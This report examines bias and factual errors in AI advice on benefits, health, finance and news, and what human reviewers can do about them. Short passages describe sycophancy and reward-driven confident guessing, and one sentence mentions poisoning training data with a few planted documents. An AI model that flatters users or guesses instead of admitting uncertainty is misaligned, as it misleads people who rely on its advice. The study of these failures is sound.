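# Bias and misinformation in AI advice, and what human intermediaries can do to correct them

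## What is AI advice, and where can a person stand between it and the one advised?

AI advice is a recommendation or explanation that an artificial intelligence system gives to someone who has to decide what to do. For example, a patient might ask whether a rash needs a doctor, or a tenant might ask whether a landlord may keep a deposit. Much of this advice now comes from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Many of the answers are right, but some are false, and some are biased towards one option or against one group of people. A common proposal is to put a person somewhere in the process to catch the bad answers.

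In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 51% used chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults in the same survey used them for health, including 25% who wanted to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% who wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, commissioned a survey of 5,026 people in April 2026 and found that 16% used AI for personal finance (*AI Consumer Research*). JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a similar share for legal problems. Of 1,428 people in the UK with a recent legal dispute, 16.3% had asked a chatbot about it. Both British surveys recruited respondents online, which probably pushes the figures up somewhat.

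### Advice, decisions and search

An AI advisory system recommends or explains a course of action, which the person is free to follow or not. Psychologists who study advice between people distinguish the advisor, who recommends, from the judge, who decides what to do with the recommendation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses this judge-advisor framework as background to measuring how much people rely on language models.

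A person subject to an automated decision lacks the judge's freedom to reject advice. If a benefits agency's software stops a payment, the claimant can appeal the decision but cannot decline to follow it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) contrasts caseworkers at American nonprofit organisations, who help people apply for food assistance, with eligibility workers in government agencies, who accept or deny the applications. An AI tool that suggests an answer to a caseworker is advisory, but if an eligibility worker always follows the same tool's suggestions, they are in practice decisions. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can also go beyond advice, because a user cannot refuse a transfer of money that the agent has already made.

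Plain search leaves the reader to put an answer together from a list of pages. According to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, AI differs from online search because it can combine a consumer's own information with wider knowledge and recommend something. The distinction is blurring, though. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. Some people therefore receive AI advice without looking for it.

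### One question, from the rule to the choice

Suppose a woman in Los Angeles receives food assistance under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), and her brother gives her $200 in cash. Must she report it as income? Gosciak and colleagues use a similar question as an example of what caseworkers face.

Even the source documents leave room for mistakes. *Income and deductions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines household income as all income from any source apart from a list of exclusions, and includes any direct payment that "can be construed to be a gain or benefit". One exclusion covers irregular income of up to $30 a quarter. Another covers nonrecurring lump sums such as tax refunds, and someone with only the federal text might well put the brother's $200 there. But in California a one-time gift is excluded only if it is not more than $30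 in three months, according to the CalFresh Guide's *50+ things that are NOT income*, so in Los Angeles the $200 counts. Arizona DES's *Gifts and Contributions*, a state policy manual, applies the same $30 limit to one-off gifts but excludes a "cash contribution" from a relative of up to $300 a quarter, and does not clearly distinguish a gift from a contribution. The federal section on income does not settle whether or when she has to report the $200.

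The model was trained on text about many such rules, probably including outdated versions and the rules of other countries. Gosciak and colleagues write that chatbots built on GPT models will generally answer correctly that the gift counts as income, but can also answer wrongly that she need not report it.

The operator, the organisation that puts the model into service, then adds instructions that users do not normally see. An operator might restrict the answers to California's programme, which would help the claimant, or require very short replies, which could leave out the sentence about the $30 limit.

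Many systems also retrieve documents by searching the web or a chosen collection, then give the model the passages that best match the question. The passage with the closest wording may come from the wrong country. For example, Work and Income, New Zealand's benefits agency, explains in *Gifts* that it does not treat one-off gifts as income, though people on certain supplements must still report them. A model that relied on this rule would mislead the woman in Los Angeles, even though the source is accurate.

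Her own wording also affects the answer. If she writes that her brother "helped with the rent", the model cannot tell whether he gave her cash, which counts, or paid the landlord directly, which does not count under the federal rule. A loan would not count either. Nava, which developed a benefits chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, found that the accuracy of the output depended on how people prompted it.

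The wording of a request can change how cautious an answer is, as well as its content. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) statistical findings that were too weak to show cause and effect. When the request called for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgement in 91.7% to 100% of trials. When it called for practical recommendations from the same findings, they did so in 6.7% to 18.3%. The scenarios concerned organisations adopting AI, so the numbers do not carry over to benefits advice, but people who want advice usually ask for practical recommendations. Okumura connects the result with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A leading question such as "I don't have to report this, do I?" invites that kind of agreement.

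The AI's answer may be two confident sentences that don't mention the documents they are based on. The claimant may read it herself, or a caseworker may read it first and explain what it means for her case. She then either reports the gift or says nothing, and she bears most of the consequences.

### Factual error, bias and misinformation

A factual error is an answer that is false, out of date or misleadingly incomplete. Raconteur, a British business publication, describes one from a test by the comparison site PsyFi Money. When asked for the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency in 2026, Claude presented the exchange Binance as registered with the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. Binance had been under an order to stop regulated activities in the UK since 2021. Anyone can catch this sort of mistake by checking the regulator's register. A fluent statement from a model that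 no source or fact supports is usually called a hallucination.

Bias is a systematic tilt of advice towards an option, viewpoint or interest, or against a group. It may be invisible in any single answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a disease-screening tool that is trained on data from a dengue outbreak and then diagnoses dengue too often, neglecting influenza and the common cold. A patient who gets the answer "dengue" may well have symptoms that fit, so the tilt can be seen only by counting diagnoses across many patients.

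Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The term suits content in circulation, while a factual error is a mistake in a particular answer. In *Benefits question confusion*, a thread on the forum of the British disability charity Scope, a claimant had collected "like, 5 different answers" about whether Christmas money was income. One was that any bank transfer counts as unearned income for Universal Credit, a British means-tested benefit. Another member replied that gifts of money count as capital and never as income. If a model repeats the bank-transfer claim, the misinformation becomes a factual error in its answer, and a user who posts that answer on a forum puts it back into circulation.

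### Four places for a person

A human intermediary is a person who stands between the AI system and the person advised, or beside them, and can change, explain or challenge the advice.

Some intermediaries work before anyone asks a question. They choose which documents the system may retrieve, write the operator's instructions and test the results. For the gift question, such a person would load California's rules and leave out New Zealand's. Testing also needs expertise. Gosciak and colleagues had two specialists in food-assistance audits confirm the right answer to each of their 770 test questions. A good choice at this stage improves every later answer, but the person who makes it never meets the claimant and cannot find out what "helped with the rent" meant.

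A person can stand between the answer and the user, either as a reviewer who approves, corrects or rejects AI answers, or as a professional who reads the answer and passes on advice in their own words. People who call for a "human in the loop" usually mean this position, and some laws require it. The intermediary can see both the answer and the client's circumstances, but has to spend time on every case. Gosciak and colleagues studied caseworkers partly because trained professionals can stop harmful answers from reaching clients, although wrong suggestions also lowered the caseworkers' own accuracy in the experiment.

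A friend, relative or adviser may instead act as the user's conversation partner. This person cannot block the advice and may hear it only second-hand. The FCA's survey found that, among British consumers who used AI while choosing a financial product, 8% to 23% then consulted friends and family, depending on the product, and 13% to 21% spoke to a real person at a financial firm. Far more, 62% to 80%, compared the advice with other information. In the JUSTICE study, only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Some already had a solicitor and used the chatbot to check the solicitor's work.

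Audit and complaint come afterwards. An auditor looks at many answers together and can find the excess of dengue diagnoses that a reviewer seeing one patient at a time would miss. A complaint starts with harm to one person. Both come too late to protect whoever was harmed first, and a complaint about a general-purpose chatbot may bring no redress. The FCA does not regulate such tools, though a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. Only 40% of the consumers in the April survey knew that they would have no formal recourse after taking investment advice from ChatGPT or Gemini. Among people who already used AI for personal finance, 41% chose at least one form of redress that does not exist in that situation.

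### When the person and the system disagree

An intermediary can change the outcome only by departing from the AI's advice, or by letting the advice change their mind. Von Felten and colleagues, who adapt a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, compare a person's judgement before and after the advice. If either the person or the AI was right at the start and the other was wrong, there are four possible results. The table applies them to a caseworker in Los Angeles and the $200 gift.

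| Caseworker's first judgement | AI advice | Caseworker's final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts (right) | It does not count (wrong) | It counts | Right to hold out |
| It counts (right) | It does not count (wrong) | It does not count | Overreliance |
| It does not count (wrong) | It counts (right) | It counts | Right to switch |
| It does not count (wrong) | It counts (right) | It does not count | Underreliance |

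Two rates follow from these outcomes:

- Relative self-reliance = right to hold out ÷ (right to hold out + overreliance)
- Relative AI reliance = right to switch ÷ (right to switch + underreliance)

Self-reliance and AI reliance would both ideally equal 1. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 10 questions that a caseworker first answered correctly, and right on 20 that she first answered incorrectly. She keeps her answer on 7 of the 10, so her self-reliance is 0.7, and switches to the chatbot's answer on 12 of the 20, so her AI reliance is 0.6. She gains 12 correct answers and loses 3, a net gain of 9. If she had always followthe chatbot, she would have gained 20 and lost 10, a net gain of 10, which is one more than she got by checking carefully. Always following the chatbot scores 1 on AI reliance but 0 on self-reliance, and never following it does the reverse. To score well on both, she has to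 tell good advice from bad and act on the difference, which is how *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance.

Published rates can have different denominators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The 1.7% is a share of all initially correct answers, so it is not comparable to relative self-reliance, which counts only those on which the AI was wrong. It is also an average, and overreliance rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

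The scheme excludes cases in which the person and the system agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same. This is sensible for measurement, but it leaves out mistakes that a caseworker and a chatbot share, which reach the claimant uncorrected. Many people who consult a chatbot also have no judgement of their own before they see its advice.

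### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. A pilot may overlook a fault because no warning light came on, or shut down a healthy engine because one did. Okumura's account of the research starts with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the tendency to limited attention, with people most likely to skip the independent check when they are under heavy mental load. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, centred on software that helps doctors with diagnoses and prescriptions, documented how excessive reliance can lead users to adopt wrong judgements. If attention is the main cause, expertise alone will not protect a reviewer with a long queue. Okumura argues that language models may worsen the problem because their fluent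 explanations make the advice more credible, and their tone is the same on every subject, so users without specialist knowledge have little to help them judge whether the advice is right.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use a system's advice even when it is better than the alternative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that people may trust their own ability to decide without help, or regard the system's advice as inferior. The name comes from research on forecasting. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people watch a statistical model make predictions, such as how well business students would do, and then choose between the model and a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. For the same reason,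 an intermediary who sees a chatbot make one bad mistake could discount its later good answers.

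## How do false answers get into AI advice, and how common are they?

AI advice needs more or less checking depending on how often it is wrong and what kinds of mistakes it contains. False answers arise in four main ways. A model may guess when it lacks a fact, or repeat a false claim from its training text. A system that searches for documents may find the wrong one. Finally, the user may leave out something important or misread the reply.

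### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and Nachum work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attributes such answers to both stages of model training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text which statements are likely. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if everything in the collection is true. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task. Take a mixture of true statements and plausible false ones, half of each, and sort them by whether the model gives them a high or a low probability. If the model's probabilities do not separate the true from the false, it will also produce false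 statements when it writes. In its simplest form the result is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of statements that the model wrongly sorts as true or false. The fraction in brackets is tiny when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. (A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.) Pretraining tends to make δ small, so a model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones will get many birthdays wrong.

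Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Large models seldom make mistakes about facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday. But many of the facts that matter in advice are arbitrary numbers that appear on few pages. California's $30 limit on gifts to people on food assistance is probably one of them, which would make models more likely to get it wrong.

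In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to give better answers and measure their progress with standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, while the tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance. Developers also train models on the preferences of human raters, who often favour confident answers over hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

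Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with 60% confidence would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by guessing, so it would score better by answering "I don't know".

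This can work only if a model has some measure of its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge reasonably well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. It also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues dispute that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and said "I don't know" to all others, would never hallucinate, though it would be far less useful than a chatbot.

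### Repeating falsehoods and balancing unequal evidence

Training text contains many mistakes, and models reproduce some of them. Post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai and colleagues note, but does not remove every error. The sources also vary in quality. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a statement on an audit of health chatbots in the journal *BMJ Open*, notes that chatbots draw on question-and-answer forums and social media. The scientific papers they use are mostly the freely available ones, which make up only 30% to 50% of published studies.

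A model can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose someone asks whether a stem-cell injection will repair a damaged knee. An answer with one paragraph on clinical trials and another, just as long, on patients' testimonials would suggest that the evidence is evenly split. The *BMJ Open* audit looked specifically for this false balance. A reviewer who checks every sentence against its source may find no errors, and would notice the problem only by knowing how strong the evidence is on each side.

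Some falsehoods are recent and widely shared. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes NewsGuard's regular test of 11 leading chatbots on provably false claims from the news. In the latest quarterly results, the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Other falsehoods may be planted deliberately. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has warned that anyone can publish text that may end up in a model's training data. An attacker needs only a small, fixed number of documents, however large the rest of the training data is.

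### Retrieving the wrong page

A search can supply a fact that the model never learned, but it can also bring up the wrong page, such as New Zealand's rule on gifts for a claimant in Los Angeles. The University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind* describes a test of 2,878 questions about 480 annual reports, none of them in the models' training data. The models were good at interpreting information but poor at finding it.

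In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC of chatbots' answers about the news, Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini presented material from a satirical Radio France segment as fact. The link it gave led to a video from a British newspaper, *The Telegraph*, that contained none of the information.

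Pages also go out of date. When the broadcasters asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of the answers had a significant problem, not counting problems with sources. Only 9% of the answers had such a problem when they asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Chatbot searches can return pages that exist to spread propaganda. Jordaan reports that when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine, almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Those answers were not necessarily false, because a chatbot can cite a page without endorsing it.

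An operator can keep out planted pages by restricting the search to a trusted collection, but the answers may not improve. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) gave four models a medical curriculum to search. Seven medical professionals and trainees compared the resulting answers with the models' original ones. They preferred the original answers from Gemini and Llama and had no significant preference with ChatGPT, according to Penn State's own account, *Calling Doctor GPT*. The panel was small and included only one board-certified physician.

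### When the conversation fails

A chatbot may have the right answer and still fail to convey it. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote ten scenarios about people with different medical conditions and first gave them directly to three models, GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care, just over 56% of the time.

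The researchers then randomly assigned almost 1,300 volunteers either to discuss a scenario with one of the three models or to use any other method they liked. Most people in the control group typed the symptoms into a search engine. Volunteers with a chatbot chose the right action about 44% of the time. They identified the condition less than 35% of the time, although the chatbot could identify 95% of the conditions. Volunteers who used a search engine identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

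Some of the chatbots' replies were wrong or incomplete, but Mahdi attributes most of the loss to how people and chatbots interacted. The volunteers tended to give information a little at a time, and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. In one scenario, the patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke. GPT-4o correctly told a volunteer who wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" to seek immediate medical attention. When another volunteer with the same scenario called it a "terrible headache", GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark, quiet room, which could have killed a real patient.

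A reviewer who saw only the second conversation might have approved the reply, because rest is reasonable advice for a migraine. The conversation didn't mention that the pain had come on suddenly, and nobody had asked. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, quotes Bean's explanation that doctors learn to ask about symptoms patients might not think to mention. An intermediary who can question the user therefore has an advantage over one who can only read the answer.

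The Oxford percentages may not apply directly to today's patients. The volunteers were following a script, and someone with a real headache might describe it more or less fully. The models dated from late 2024, and OpenAI told Riddle that it had since corrected some of the problems. The conversation was not the only source of error, since the models recommended the wrong action in more than four out of ten cases even when given the full scenario. Riddle also describes a study from Mount Sinai in New York, in which chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies but had trouble judging how long a patient could wait in more complicated cases. OpenAI objected that this study did not reflect how people actually use ChatGPT.

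Chatbots can ask for details that users leave out. For *Can AI replace financial advice?*, the British consumer organisation Which? put 15 of the most searched-for personal finance questions to five chatbots. One was how much the user could borrow for a mortgage, which nobody can answer without knowing the person's circumstances. Which? found that the chatbots were generally good at asking for the missing details. Users can also help by writing more structured prompts. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and researchers simulated the results of following the advice from age 22 to 89. The models, GPT-5.2, GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, coped less well with shocks such as unemployment and tended to let investments drift from their intended mix. More structured prompts improved the advice, though there was still often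 too little rebalancing.

### Error rates in finance

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026) is the largest recent test of AI models' financial answers. Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, asked 18 models 121 questions about topics such as pensions, tax and debt. It put each question to each model five times, which produced more than 10,000 answers. The main results, reported in Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026), exclude one model that its maker had retired.

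| Models and questions | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models, all questions | 57% |
| Easiest questions (general knowledge, no calculation) | 46% |
| Hard questions (several parts, interacting tax rules) | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), the best free model | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best model overall | 39% |
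| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), hard questions only | 67% |

The results depend heavily on how the answers were graded. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Suppose a full answer needs five such points and a model includes each one 90% of the time. If the omissions are independent, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its answers will contain all five. With ten points the pass rate falls to 35%, so a model that includes nearly all the required points can still fail most of the hard questions.

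The kinds of mistake are more informative than the total. Incomplete answers made up 37.1% of the failures, and another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated ones for 2.3%. If 57% of answers failed, roughly 3.5% of all answers failed because of an invented rule. That is much less alarming than 57%, but still a lot for advice people might use to plan a pension. Omissions can also be expensive, and a reviewer may find them harder to catch than false statements because there is no statement to check.

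金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, describes two of the worst answers. One model invented a rule that people with British student loans can stop repaying when they move abroad. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule incorrectly, and someone who acted on its answer could have faced a bill of £17,500. According to Randall, the wrong answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as the right ones.

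Saturn sells specialised software to more than 750 advice firms, so both it and those firms benefit from a finding that public chatbots are unreliable. Saturn also chose the questions and the pass standard. Neither fact makes its numbers wrong, but a test with graded marks can give a very different impression. Which? scored answers out of 100, and its expert gave Gemini 90 for explaining equity release, a way for older homeowners to borrow against or sell part of their home. All five chatbots correctly named the two main types of equity release. The two tests do not contradict each other, because that question is much easier than one about interacting tax rules.

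### Error rates in health

Studies of the newer models in health are small. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reported a test of ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity on a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers, or 18%, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the researchers' definition of potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini each gave four of these eight answers, and ChatGPT and Perplexity gave none. Eleven answers from each chatbot are too few to tell reliably which is best. A chatbot that was wrong 20% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of answering 11 independent questions without a mistake.

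A user who asks a chatbot for references to check its answer may get fictitious ones. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, from August 2026, found that the share of references that did not exist ranged from 18.2% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. The article also cites an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues of patients' requests for medical advice. In that study, the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama.

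In the *BMJ Open* audit, published in April 2026, the figure was higher: half of 250 chatbot answers were problematic, and 20% of the 250 were highly problematic. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. They counted an answer as problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. Open-ended questions, which typically called for a list of suggestions, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Only two questions were refused, which fits the argument that training rewards answering over admitting ignorance.

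The researchers worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that most people do not word their health questions carefully. Someone who has just read that a supplement cures cancer may well ask a loaded question without meaning to. The 50% is best read as an estimate for loaded questions on subjects where misinformation is common, not for health questions in general.

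Mingole and colleagues tried to get closer to ordinary use by inviting students and staff at Penn State to a contest in autumn 2024. The 34 participants submitted 212 chatbot answers to real or imagined health problems. Nine physicians divided up the answers and rated each one from 0 to 5. An answer counted as accurate if it scored at least 3, labelled "average", for validity, and 76.2% did. For harm, 67.3% scored below 3, so at least 8.9% of the answers counted as accurate but scored 3 or more for harm.

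The contest differed somewhat from ordinary use because it offered prizes for the best answers and one for the most harmful, which gave contestants a reason to look for extremes. Only one physician rated each answer, and another might have disagreed. Two thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o did better, with 84.6% of its answers accurate, but it gave only 26 answers, and Llama3-8b's score of 50% is based on six.

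### Error rates in news

People act on chatbots' answers about the news, even though these are not usually advice, and the broadcasters' audit of them is unusually broad. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries collected 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which they then assessed. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing sources and sources that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and significant problems with missing context affected 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any of the others, mainly because of its sourcing.

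The 20% figure is more relevant than the 45% to how often the answers were factually wrong. The study's design may also have affected the sourcing figure, because each question began by asking the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few users do. The journalists also worked for the broadcasters whose material the chatbots were using, and those broadcasters want more control over that use.

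The chatbots refused to answer only 17 (0.5%) of 3,113 questions, a set that included some added by individual broadcasters. In an earlier BBC study, the refusal rate was 3%. Fewer refusals are an improvement if the chatbot can answer correctly, but otherwise they mean more guessing.

### Newer models and human advisers

Of these auditors, only the BBC has repeated its test, and the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Saturn also found that newer models were generally more accurate. The Penn State answers were more than a year and a half old when the researchers presented them at a conference in June 2026, and the *BMJ Open* answers were 14 months old on publication. Even the models Saturn tested now have successors. The older percentages therefore probably overstate how often the best current models would fail the same tests, though many people use free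 versions, which did worse in Saturn's test.

A study's overall error rate may go out of date sooner than the differences it finds between types of question. Chatbots did worse on multi-part tax questions than on simple ones, on open-ended health questions than on closed ones, and on fast-moving news than on settled facts. An intermediary with limited time could first check answers to the types of question that chatbots did worse on.

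None of the four large audits tested human professionals on the same questions with the same grading. According to Penn State's account, the chatbots' error rate was roughly double that of human physicians, but the physicians in the study only rated answers. A financial adviser who had to answer Saturn's hard questions in one go, without looking anything up, might fail many of them too. In practice, an adviser would look up the rule and ask the client for more details, which a test of single written answers doesn't measure.

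People who ask a chatbot for advice would often not see a professional otherwise. Only about 9% of British adults receive regulated financial advice, according to 金融界. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that advice from AI tools is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. But volunteers in the Oxford experiment identified more conditions with a search engine than with a chatbot, which is a reason not to assume he is right.

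## How does AI advice become slanted?

AI advice can be free of factual errors and still be biased. This bias has four main sources. A model can reproduce a bias in its training text, fit its advice to a stereotype of the user, agree too readily with what the user already thinks, or follow an operator's instruction to favour a product. The operator's instruction is deliberate, but the other three can arise without anyone intending them.

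### Patterns inherited from training data

A model will probably mention an investment often in its advice if that investment appears often in its training text. University of St.Gallen's *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (2025) describes a test of this by Philipp Winder, Christian Hildebrand and Jochen Hartmann. They asked three popular models to advise fictional investors of various ages and appetites for risk, and compared the suggested portfolios with a cheap global share fund.

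The models put about 93% of the money into American shares, against 59% in the global fund. They also favoured technology and consumer companies, shares that had recently been trading heavily, and actively managed funds, which usually charge more. If American shares fell by 30% and all others stayed the same, a person who had invested $10,000 on this advice would lose $2,790, instead of $1,770 in the global fund. Advice can be slanted in this way even if everything the model writes about each company is true.

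Adding "I don't want to pay management fees" to the request improved the advice only a little. A general request to avoid common investing mistakes worked better but did not remove all the hidden risks.

The models did better in a larger test. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 investor profiles, which differed in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience. The advice was generally suitable, and on past data the portfolios would have performed about as well as professionally managed ones. Some results were consistent with home bias, the common habit among human investors of investing too much in their own country. Gender made no detectable difference to the advice, although other studies have found that human advisers discriminate by gender.

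The two studies are compatible, because a portfolio can match professionals' past returns and still be poorly diversified, particularly if American shares did well in the period studied. Professionals may also have some of the same habits. The bias resembles human habits, which suggests that it comes from the training text, but later stages of training could also contribute.

### Different advice for different people

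A model can pick up clues about a user from a name, a pronoun or a turn of phrase, and it may adjust its answer to fit. This is often useful, because a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same chest pain may need different advice. The adjustment becomes bias when the difference between the users should not affect the answer. Researchers test for bias by changing only the clue to the user's identity and comparing the answers.

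*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested whether AI advice on negotiating a job offer differs by the candidate's gender. The main experiment sent 80,000 requests to four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The candidates had the same qualifications, experience and type of job, and only their first names and pronouns varied. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama to $15,915 with Claude.

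The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate for. The odds of a higher ranking for women than for men were 2.32 times as great for remote or hybrid work, 2.26 times for parental leave, 0.63 times for help with relocation and 0.61 times for shares or share options. None of the requests to the models mentioned children or a wish to work from home. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more they associated an item with a caregiver, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men, with a correlation of 0.71.

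Salary gaps of this kind are fairly easy to measure, but the ranking may matter just as much. A woman told to ask for flexible hours gets reasonable advice, but she cannot see that a man with her CV would have been told to ask for shares. The experiment did not follow real candidates, so it does not show how much the advice would change what people earn. It also used only stereotypically White names.

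Users may reveal who they are without giving a name. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics were on record. The researchers added the same question to the end of each conversation and compared the answers of two openly available models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. A doctor had confirmed that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on the user's demographics.

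In some subjects, the models responded differently to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce a statistically significant difference on about 5% of them. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although the eligibility rules were the same. Older people were less likely to be advised to see a doctor for the same symptoms.

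These results probably overstate how often a user would get a different answer. For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues selected the ones that each model was least certain about, where answers are easiest to change. They also measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can shift slightly without changing the answer. The differences in recommended salaries were small, at most just over $400.

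The direction of the bias also varied. Llama 3 recommended slightly higher starting salaries for women than for men, the opposite of what Born and colleagues found with a later Llama model and a different task. On legal questions, the answers from Llama 3 and Qwen 3 tended to shift in opposite directions for the same groups. An adviser therefore cannot correct the bias with a fixed rule, such as adding 5% to every woman's salary target. Someone has to measure the bias for each model and type of question.

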